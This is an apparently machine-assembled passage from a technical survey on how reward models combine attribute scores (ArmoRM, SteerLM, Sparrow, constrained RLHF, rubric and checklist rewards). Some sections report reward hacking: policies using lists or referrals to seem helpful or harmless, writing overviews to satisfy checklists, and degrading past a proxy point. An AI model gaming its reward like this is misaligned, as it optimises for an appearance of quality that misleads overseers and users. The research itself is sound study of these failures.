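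The datasets used different scales, so the team converted every rating to a range from 0 to 1. This gives the scales the same end points but not the same spread of ratings. In the first HelpSteer dataset, for example, helpfulness would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 after conversion and coherence about 0.19. The team also kept similar attributes separate, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because people rated the first and GPT-4 rated the second.

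#### Removing the correlation with verbosity

Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. ArmoRM's weights can't be negative, so it couldn't use NVIDIA's solution of a negative weight. The team instead subtracted some of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Each adjusted score is the attribute's score minus $\lambda_i$ times the verbosity score, with $\lambda_i$ chosen so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback responses. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 for helpfulness. A response with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity then gets 0.35, while a shorter one with 0.7 and 0.4 gets 0.5 and now ranks higher.

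The adjustment treats the whole correlation between length and score as bias. If longer answers are more helpful on average because they explain more, it takes away credit they deserve. Even with zero correlation over one dataset, the score can still favour length on some prompts and brevity on others. The developers, not the raters, made the value judgment that length should earn nothing on average.

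#### The preference stage

A second, much smaller network, called the gating network, reads the prompt and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'$$

The gating network's input doesn't include the response, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights. In a made-up example with two attributes, response A scores 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, and response B scores 0.3 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness. If the network gives safety a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, A has the higher overall score, 0.75 to 0.48. If the weights are 0.05 and 0.95, B has the higher score, 0.87 to about 0.43.

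The team trained the gating network on pairs of responses from ten datasets, using the Bradley-Terry loss and keeping the rest of the model frozen. Because the scores lie close together, the team first multiplied the gap between each pair's scores by a learned constant that started at 100. At that value, a gap of 0.01 gives the higher-scoring response a 0.73 probability of being preferred. People chose the preferred response in some pairs, but in others the choice was derived from ratings, including GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback.

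On a version of RewardBench that includes older test sets at half weight, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The Bradley-Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model scored 89.3. Most of the gain over the Bradley-Terry model came from reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and Chat-Hard (65.1 to 76.8). The result is impressive for a small model, but it doesn't show that varying the weights caused the gain, because ArmoRM also learned from more data, including ratings of code and preferences about mathematics. The team would have had to compare the gating network with fixed weights fitted to the same pairs to isolate its effect.

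Because the team released the model, anyone can look up the 19 weights for a given prompt and see, for instance, whether most of a response's reward came from a formatting attribute. It is much harder to tell why the network produced those weights, since they come from three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Outsiders can check the weights only one prompt at a time, whereas they could read a general policy from NVIDIA's five numbers.

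### Overall judgments behind the attribute weights

Both ArmoRM's gating network and the model that supplies its representation were trained on overall preferences, although ArmoRM is sometimes presented as an alternative to such training. OpenAI's method also uses overall judgments, through a policy that ranks whole responses and a reward model trained on choices about helpfulness. In both methods, the attribute scores supplement the overall judgments.

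Weights fitted to people's choices can also reproduce the faults in those choices. If overall quality scores underweight factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues found, attribute weights fitted to those scores will underweight them too, even if the attribute ratings record the errors accurately. The developer could at least see the low weight and raise it, which is difficult in a model with a single output.

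### Values chosen by the user

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *SteerLM* that RLHF builds in implicit values that users can't control when they use the assistant. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, trains without a reward and lets users request attribute values directly.

The developer first trains a model on human labels to predict attribute ratings, then uses it to rate a large collection of existing responses. The developer fine-tunes the assistant on these responses, with the predicted ratings included in the prompt. The assistant learns what a response rated 4 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity looks like, so a user can ask for one. As an optional last step, the developer rates new responses from the assistant and trains it on those too. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still used such prompts as a baseline for a newer method of control.

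A negative weight on verbosity always favours the shorter of two otherwise equal responses, whereas a user can request a verbosity of 2 to get a response that is neither terse nor long. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to choosing between finished responses. A language model scores each response on the HelpSteer2 attributes, and a program picks the one whose scores have the smallest Euclidean distance from the user's targets. The scores can be reused for any of the 3,125 possible sets of targets. But when no response matches the targets exactly, the method implicitly gives every attribute equal weight, because Euclidean distance counts a one-point miss on correctness the same as a one-point miss on verbosity.

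#### SteerLM 2.0

Nothing in the original SteerLM training checks that the assistant's responses have the requested values. Wang and colleagues added such a check in SteerLM 2.0. It aims for this distribution over responses $y$ to prompt $x$, given requested values $a$:

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability, according to the reward model, that the response has the requested ratings. The second is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model would write it. Suppose response A has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.01, and response B has 0.1 and 0.03. The products are 0.006 and 0.003, so the assistant should give A twice as often as B, although the ordinary model would give B three times as often as A.

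The reward model predicts a single number for each attribute, so the team used a beta distribution around each prediction to turn it into probabilities. For a predicted rating of 3, the distribution has a standard deviation of about a third of a point. The original SteerLM assistant then wrote ten responses to each prompt, and training raised the probability of the responses it produced less often than the formula requires.

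After two rounds, SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.28 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions graded by GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 8.17 for the original method and 7.96 before either was applied. The team used MT Bench to decide which saved versions to keep, which favours this result. On Arena Hard and AlpacaEval, SteerLM 2.0 scored slightly lower than the model it started from.

None of these tests measured whether users got what they asked for. In all of them, the team set helpfulness, correctness and coherence to 4, and complexity and verbosity to 2. They had set all five to 4 for the first HelpSteer, but lowered two because responses in the newer dataset were about three times as long. This suggests that a user would need to know something about the training data to choose values well. The team also warns that some combinations of ratings are rare in the data. A user who requests one of these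 may not get it.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports a separate attempt to reproduce SteerLM. The resulting assistant drifted far from its starting model and wrote text with very high perplexity. That version differed from the original in several ways, so the method may not be at fault.

#### Inferring a user's weights from comparisons

Most people would struggle to say whether they want a verbosity of 2 or 3, and in PRISM, participants' stated priorities barely helped to predict their ratings. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) instead infers a user's weights from a series of choices between two responses. The method assumes that the user chooses according to a weighted sum of known attribute scores, with some random error.

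The program starts by assigning equal probability to every set of weights. After each choice, it multiplies the probability of the sets that agree with the choice by $1-\gamma$ and the probability of those that don't by $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a small number such as 0.2, and rescales the total to 1. If $\gamma$ were zero, a single careless choice would permanently rule out the user's true weights. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, their probability falls but can rise again after later choices. To learn quickly, the program asks about pairs for which the two answers are about equally likely under its current probabilities, so each choice counts against roughly half of the possibilities.

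With four attributes, the estimates settled within about 20 comparisons for perfectly consistent users and 40 for somewhat inconsistent ones. But all the users were simulated and chose according to the same weighted-sum formula that the program assumed, which real people may not do. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the same weights in every context, whereas PRISM participants weighted length differently depending on the type of conversation. Forty comparisons is also a lot to ask of someone who only wants shorter answers.

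The weights in this method again come from overall choices, but the user makes them. The user can inspect and correct the result, which no rater or outside critic can do for them. The developer still decides which attributes to include and how to score each one. Harmlessness is one of the three attributes in Oh and colleagues' assistant experiment, and their model allows weights as low as zero. A developer who offered this to the public would have to decide whether to set a minimum, and that decision would affect people other than the user.

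## Weighted sums and other ways to combine scores

After choosing weights, a developer still has to choose a formula for combining the scores. Most developers use a weighted sum, but other formulas can rank the same two responses in the opposite order. Suppose responses A and B have these scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Correctness | Harmlessness | Concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
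| Response B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

B is perfect on two attributes but fairly harmful, while A is reasonable on all three. Which one wins depends on the formula.

| Formula | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.700 | 0.733 | B |
| Weighted sum, half the weight on harmlessness | 0.725 | 0.600 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.684 | 0.585 | A |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| Average, after rejecting harmlessness below 0.5 | 0.700 | rejected | A |

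### Trading one attribute for another

Averages and weighted sums are compensatory, meaning a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, B's advantages of 0.2 on correctness and 0.5 on concision outweigh its deficit of 0.6 on harmlessness. If the developer raises the weight on harmlessness and splits the rest equally between the other two attributes, A scores higher once the harmlessness weight exceeds about 0.37.

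A larger weight changes how much a gain on one attribute offsets a loss on another, but it still allows the tradeoff. This is hard to defend for some kinds of harm. If a user asks how to poison someone, correct and concise instructions are worse than muddled ones, yet correctness and concision both raise the weighted sum.

Some balanced responses can't get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, a dangerous answer scores 1 and 0, and a careful partial answer scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the partial answer always gets 0.4, while at least one of the other two gets 0.5 or more. With a geometric mean, the partial answer scores highest because it still gets 0.4 and the others get 0.

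The geometric mean multiplies the $K$ scores and takes the $K$th root, so the effect of changing a score depends on the proportional change. Doubling B's harmlessness from 0.2 to 0.4 has the same effect as doubling any other score. A low score therefore lowers the mean sharply, but high scores on other attributes can still make up for it unless it is zero. If B's harmlessness were 0.35, B would win by 0.705 to 0.684.

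The result also depends on where the scale starts. If the developer added 2 to every score in the example, B would have the higher geometric mean, whereas adding a constant never changes the order of two sums. Bradley-Terry scores have no meaningful zero and can be negative, so a developer has to convert them before multiplying.

The minimum is fully non-compensatory, since only an improvement in the lowest score can raise it. It also discards the other scores, so a response with 0.5 on all three attributes would tie with A, although A is clearly better.

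Both formulas are more sensitive than the average to errors in the lowest score. If a rater's mistake changes B's harmlessness by 0.01, the average changes by about 0.003, the geometric mean by about 0.01 and the minimum by exactly 0.01. The minimum also gets less reliable as the number of attributes grows. Suppose a response deserves 0.8 on every attribute, but each score is equally likely to come out as 0.6 or 1.0. The minimum will be 0.6 seven times out of eight with three attributes, and almost always with ten.

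A threshold ignores differences between scores on the same side of it. With the harmlessness threshold at 0.5, a response scoring 1.0, 0.51 and 1.0 would easily beat A, while one scoring 1.0, 0.49 and 1.0 would be rejected, so a scoring error of 0.02 could decide between the two. Thresholds can also stall reinforcement learning. If every response in a batch fails and gets the same reward, the policy can't learn which failures were closer to passing.

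### Sparrow's two formulas

DeepMind used both a product and a sum for Sparrow. To choose among finished replies, Glaese and colleagues gave each one the score

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{R_{\text{pr}}}}{e^{R_{\text{pr}}} + e^{\bar{R}_{\text{pr}}}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $R_{\text{pr}}$ is the reply's preference score and $\bar{R}_{\text{pr}}$ is the average preference score on a validation set. The first factor converts the preference score into the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers the reply to one with an average score. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores, where $R_{\text{rule}_i}$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$.

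If harmlessness is the only rule in the example, and the preference factor is the average of the other two scores (0.65 for A and almost 1 for B), A wins by 0.52 to 0.20.

With many rules, a reply's appeal can make up for a likely rule violation more easily than the formula suggests. Suppose a reply follows each of 23 rules with probability 0.99, so the geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.99. If the probability for one rule drops to 0.1, the geometric mean falls only to about 0.90. A reply with a 90% chance of breaking one rule could therefore outscore a compliant reply of average appeal if raters preferred it to an average reply slightly more than 55% of the time. Without the $n$th root, the same drop would cut the score to about a tenth of its value.

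For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues used the sum of normalised scores described earlier, with two penalties:

$$R_{\text{agent}} = \tilde{R}_{\text{pr}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{R}_{\text{rule}_i} - \left(\beta T + \gamma\, \mathbb{1}_{\text{invalid}}\right)$$

The tildes mark the normalised scores. The last term subtracts a small amount for each of the reply's $T$ tokens, to encourage concision, and a large amount if the reply is badly formatted.

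Either response in the example can win under this formula. If the preference and rule scores have equal standard deviations, A wins. If the preference scores have half the standard deviation of the rule scores, B wins, because normalising doubles the preference scores' relative influence. As printed, the formula also normalises each rule separately, so breaking a rule lowers the reward more if scores for that rule vary little. With 23 rules, a drop from 0.99 to 0.1 on one rule lowers the reward by about 0.77 if that rule's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, but by only 0.15 if the standard deviation is 0.25.

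Reranking made people prefer the replies more often for every kind of model the team tried, whether prompted, fine-tuned or trained with reinforcement learning. Combining reinforcement learning with reranking gave the best results for both preference and resistance to probing. These results don't show whether the sum or the product combines scores better, because the team used the sum to train the policy and the product only to choose among its replies.

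### The probability of being good on every attribute

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) show in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* how to get the effect of a product from ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. They call a response "good" on an attribute if a rater would prefer it to a reference response, which for harmlessness could be a refusal such as "I can't answer that." If the response has score $r$ and the reference has score $r^{\text{ref}}$, the Bradley-Terry probability that the response is good is $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$.

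The next step uses a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$. If $u$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the price of moving, the ideal trained policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^u$ and then rescales. If a developer wants to multiply it by the probability that the response is good, $u$ has to be the logarithm of that probability. For several attributes, the probability that a response is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities, provided the judgments are independent. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

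$$u = \sum_k \log \sigma(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}})$$

The example shows how much this differs from adding the raw scores. Here we treat A's and B's scores as probabilities of being good, and lower B's two perfect scores to 0.99 because a probability of 1 would require an infinite Bradley-Terry score. Relative to the references, the raw scores then add up to 2.8 for A and 7.8 for B. With $\gamma = 1$, training on that sum would raise the probability of B relative to A by a factor of about 150. The transformed scores add up to −1.14 for A and −1.63 for B, so training on them would instead raise the probability of A relative to B by a factor of 1.6.

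The transformation also reduces the reward for making a good response slightly better. A response far below the reference gains almost a full unit of reward for each extra unit of score, while one far above it gains almost nothing. Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. A reward model probably can't reliably distinguish these responses, so the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

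#### Tests on helpfulness and harmlessness

The team trained separate reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. A larger reward model, trained on the same data, scored the responses. A response counted as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both attributes.

Training on the transformed sum gave more wins than training on the best of nine weighted sums, at every distance from the initial policy. Its advantage was largest far from the initial policy, where the weighted sum's results got worse, a sign of reward hacking. The transformed sum also did better when the team picked the best of up to 191 responses from the untrained policy. There was little reward hacking there, so the gain probably came from requiring both attributes to be good.

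In separate tests with one attribute at a time, policies trained on transformed scores relied less on known shortcuts, such as using lists to seem helpful or referring people to professionals to seem harmless. Both parts of the transformation were necessary. In a test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero made the results worse.

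The win criterion requires success on both attributes. The transformed sum rewards the same thing, so the criterion favours it. A developer willing to accept slightly more harm for much more helpfulness would have scored the responses differently. The judge could also have the same flaws as the reward models.

With this method, developers choose references instead of weights. If they lower the reference for helpfulness, responses count as helpful enough sooner, and training concentrates on harmlessness. For reinforcement learning, the best weighted sum put 0.6 on helpfulness, so Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at roughly the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses. For picking from many responses, equal weights had worked best, so they used the median. A developer may find "better than three-quarters of current responses" easier to discuss than a weight of 0.6,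 but choosing that reference is still a value judgment.

The independence assumption can also fail. Suppose half of raters consider a response good on both helpfulness and correctness, and the other half on neither. The true probability of being good on both is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.25. This double counting would be a problem for attributes as closely related as helpfulness and correctness are in HelpSteer2.

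In a later test on people's overall choices, *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only a small benefit from a version of the log-sigmoid sum. It predicted 59.5% of choices, compared with 58.9% for averaging the normalised scores of the same three existing reward models and 60.2% for the best of the three alone. But these models all judged whole responses, and two were clearly weaker than the third, so requiring a response to be good according to all three makes less sense than requiring it to be both helpful and harmless.

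### Holding an attribute at a target level

Safe RLHF, mentioned earlier, sets a limit on harm instead of adding harmlessness to the total. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives its objective in this form:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

Here $r$ is the helpfulness reward, $c$ is the harm score, and $\tau$ is the limit on the average harm score over all responses. A single response can exceed $\tau$ as long as the average does not.

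Suppose a policy can produce only A or B, and the reward is the average of correctness and concision, which is 0.65 for A and 1.0 for B. Harmlessness is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and its average must be at least 0.5. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the best policy gives B half the time, which brings average harmlessness to 0.5. If each response had to score at least 0.5, B would be ruled out. The constraint on the average limits how much other attributes can make up for low harmlessness, but it still lets safe responses make up for harmful ones. Some later variants therefore limit the probability of violating the constraint, or constrain the whole distribution of scores.

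#### A weight that adjusts itself

Training usually enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as a weight on the constrained attribute. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a policy that maximises a weighted sum while $\lambda$ rises if the policy violates the constraint and falls, though never below zero, if the policy more than satisfies it.

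In the example, A and B have equal totals of about 1.12 when $\lambda$ is about 0.58 ($0.65 + 0.58 \times 0.8$ for A and $1.0 + 0.58 \times 0.2$ for B). This is the same tipping point as before, because a weight of 0.58 against 1 for the rest is 37% of the total weight. The developer chooses a level of harmlessness, and training finds the weight that produces it.

The method can be unstable. With $\lambda$ slightly above 0.58 the best policy always gives A, and slightly below it always gives B, so training could swing between the two. The penalty for moving away from the initial policy reduces these swings. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the mathematical guarantees for such methods hold only for an average of the policies reached during training, and that averaging the parameters of large models isn't feasible. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*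 (2024), which proposes a competing method, also describes Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only while average harm is above the limit. In the example, any penalty weight above 0.58 would stop the policy from giving B more than half the time. A smaller weight would let it give B every time, so the developer has to choose a large enough weight in advance.

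#### Limits on good scores

Constraints can also stop training from pushing a desirable score too high. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either reward alone, a separate evaluation score rose at first, then fell once the reward passed a level they call a proxy point.

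The two rewards were correlated, and the best combination of levels differed from the two separate proxy points. The team estimated this combination by fitting a surface to the evaluation scores from several training runs. One of their methods keeps the policy as close as possible to the initial one while holding each reward at its target. A reward's multiplier rises when the reward is below its target and falls when the reward is above it. The multiplier can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. By contrast, a weighted sum with fixed positive weights always gives more credit for a higher score.

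Moskovitz and colleagues report that constrained training improved evaluation performance. However, the evaluation score averaged automatic measures of wording and diversity, and the model they trained, GPT-2, is tiny by current standards. Finding the targets also requires a trustworthy evaluation, which for an AI assistant would usually mean more human ratings. To save computation, the team developed a version of the method that searches for the targets during a single training run.

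How quickly the multipliers adjust also matters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a reimplementation in which the original formula for limiting the multipliers kept them high for too long after the policy had met its targets. Replacing that formula with simple clipping let them adjust faster.

### Unequal gaps between good and bad scores

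Equally weighted criteria can also differ in influence because a model judge is more decisive about some than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a response satisfies each criterion. The score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", so it is positive if the judge favours "Yes". The gain of criterion $k$ is the gap between the average scores of responses that satisfy it and those that don't:

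$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{satisfied}] - \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{not satisfied}]$$

A criterion with nominal weight $w_k$ has an effective weight of $w_k\Delta_k$. For one judge, Mistral-7B, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

Fan and colleagues divide the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts: the difference if all gains were equal, the effect of unequal gains, and the judge's remaining errors. Suppose one response satisfies two criteria with gains of 4 each, and another satisfies only a third criterion, with a gain of 10. If each gain were 6, the average of the three, the first response would lead by 6/3 = 2. The unequal gains subtract 2.67, so the second response wins by 0.67 although it satisfies fewer criteria.

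Unequal gains can also help if the better response happens to satisfy the high-gain criteria. On PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, averaging Mistral's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better response and 86.4% when it favored the worse one.

The obvious remedy is to rescale every criterion so that its gain is 1. The table shows how this and several alternatives affected the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order.

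| Scores averaged | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
| Raw, with gains equalised | 70.3% | 12.4% | 79.1% | 21.9% |
| Yes or no | 31.4% | 2.3% | 62.8% | 17.2% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 74.6% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 36.1% |
| Clipped | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% |

Equalising the gains lowered accuracy every time, even though the team calculated the gains from the correct labels. A small gain often means the judge can't tell whether a response satisfies the criterion, so dividing by it magnifies the judge's errors along with the useful signal. Yes-or-no answers did worst, mainly because they produced many ties.

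Fan and colleagues' own method clips extreme scores and needs no correct labels. For each prompt, it splits all the scores into a low and a high cluster and uses the two medians as limits. If the scores are −20, −6, −5, 3, 4 and 15, the medians are −6 and 4, so −20 becomes −6 and 15 becomes 4. Two responses can then differ by at most 10 points on any criterion, compared with 35 before.

The improvement over raw scores was small except with Qwen on RubricHub-6, where a model rather than people had reviewed the labels. With Qwen on PointRubric, clipping beat the probabilities by one group out of 417. Switching from Mistral to the better judge helped more than any change to the formula.

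Clipping limits the effect of very low scores, while the log-sigmoid sum preserves it. With a reference of zero, a score of −20 contributes about −20 to a log-sigmoid sum, which is enough to give almost any response a low rank. After clipping, it counts the same as a score of −6. Clipping makes sense if extreme scores mostly reflect the judge's confidence, but not if they mark serious harm. The study couldn't detect this problem because it defined the correct order by the number of criteria each response satisfied. It therefore tested how well each method reproduces an equal-weight sum, which would rank a response like B, which fails only on harmlessness, above one that fails on both correctness and concision.

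Giving some criteria more weight didn't reliably help either. A further test used PointRubric's official weights, which count "hard" criteria three times as much as "soft" ones, to determine the correct order. Using these weights in the reward lowered accuracy in four of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in two. Weights learned from labeled rankings raised accuracy in nine, presumably because they could adjust for the judge's unequal gains.

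Clipping made a larger difference when the team trained Mistral-7B to write, with Qwen as the judge. On WritingBench, where another model grades the writing from 10 to 100, Mistral-7B scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 on probabilities and 52.2 on clipped scores. These are averages over three training runs, and results varied much less between runs than between methods. One reason may be that under GRPO, a single extreme score shrinks the effect of every other score difference in its group.

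## Checklists written for each prompt

HelpSteer raters score every response on the same five scales. Since 2025, many developers have instead used rubrics written for individual prompts. For example, the rubric for a medical question might have a criterion about the right dose instead of a general scale for correctness. One language model usually writes the criteria, another judges whether a response meets them, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. Experiments with these rubrics compare ways of questioning a model judge, so their results may not hold for human raters.

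### A rubric and its score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two datasets of such rubrics from Scale AI. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini for about 20,000 science prompts. Both models could see a reference answer. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). For training, the team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and worded the pitfalls so that avoiding the mistake earns credit.

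One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast can cause complications. The table shows a shortened version of the rubric and how two made-up responses would do. Response A works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq. Response B recommends 150 mEq as a partial correction and warns against correcting too fast, but shows no calculation.

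| Criterion | Label | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains the partial correction | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation steps | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | No |
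| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The reward is the share of the total weight that a response earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Response A scores 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 and response B scores 2.6/5.3 = 0.49, so A ranks higher even though it recommends more than five times the right dose.

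### One sum or one verdict

Gunjal and colleagues call this sum explicit aggregation. They compared it with implicit aggregation, an overall judgment in which the judge reads the response and the whole rubric, then gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Such a judge can treat the wrong dose as disqualifying even though no formula requires it.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training on a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weighted sums easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune. Using the same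 four general criteria for every prompt produced worse results than using prompt-specific rubrics.

The two methods differed in more than how they combined the criteria. For the sum, the judge answered yes or no to each criterion separately, so a half-met criterion counted as fully met or not met at all, while the single rating had ten levels. The sum also depended on weights the team chose by hand, and other weights might have worked better.

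A smaller experiment shows how much the rubric itself contributes. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. In every row, the judge gave one overall rating.

| What the judge could see besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
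| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |

The 12-point gain from the first row to the fourth comes entirely from giving the judge better information, because it never scored the criteria separately. HealthBench also uses rubrics to score responses, which probably favours policies trained with rubrics. The paper describes even the weakest rubric method as significantly better than the reference answer alone, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

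Importance labels had little effect. Removing them raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2. Two tables give different scores, 35.9 and 37.2, for what looks like the same setup, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

JudgmentBench did not test implicit aggregation with people. Its lawyers did better with comparisons than with rubrics, but they never gave a single rating with the rubric in view. People might benefit from implicit aggregation as the model judge did, or they might skim a long list and rate the response on first impression.

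### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods for judging the same kind of data. The team created checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. For each request, small models produced responses of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote yes-or-no questions, weighted from 0 to 100, about the ways a response could fail.

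In early experiments, the policy learned to write high-level overviews of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added one general item to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. To satisfy it, a response must address the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a suitable tone.

The same 72-billion-parameter model then judged pairs of responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It scored each response 25 times on each checklist item, from 0 to 100, and the team averaged those scores. For items that code can check exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged the judge's score with the result of a small program. The team labeled the response with the higher weighted average as preferred and trained the smaller model on these pairs with DPO.

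They repeated the training with pairs chosen in other ways. Two versions used reward models, and two used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. In one of those, the judge gave a single overall score, again averaged over 25 attempts. In the other, it rated the four UltraFeedback attributes, which include truthfulness and helpfulness.

| Pairs chosen by | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
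|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 82.6 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 79.4 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 81.2 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge, four fixed attributes | 80.8 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Judge, one overall score | 81.5 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge, checklist | 84.4 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The FollowBench figures are the share of constraints satisfied, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length. On a fifth benchmark, IFEval, only the checklist method raised the average score, from 77.3 to 78.6.

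The title overstates these results, because each reward did best on the tests that resembled it. Checklists did best on FollowBench, InFoBench and IFEval, which, like the checklist reward, test whether a response meets a list of explicit requirements. The Skywork reward model, which learned from pairwise preferences, did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a model compares whole answers.

The last two rows of the table are more informative about how to question a judge. Replacing one overall score with a checklist improved all four results by 2.9 to 8.0 points. In one example, the judge gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled mix of several languages. With the checklist, it scored them 95.2 and 0.

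Some of the improvement may have come from the programs the checklist method used or from its extra computation, since scoring every item 25 times takes far more computation than scoring the whole response 25 times. The programs don't explain all of the gain, at least on FollowBench, where the share of requests with every constraint satisfied was 75.3% with the programs, 73.8% without them, and 70.3% with the overall score. Checklist quality also mattered. When the model wrote the checklists from the request alone, without seeing flawed responses, the IFEval average was 76.9 instead of 78.6.

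The checklist scores were less accurate than either reward model on most of RewardBench, especially on safety, where the checklist method gave the right response the higher score 71.4% of the time, compared with over 90% for the reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues don't present the method as a substitute for safety training. The method is also slow, since scoring the pairs took about four days on eight H100 processors.

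### How policies exploit the sum

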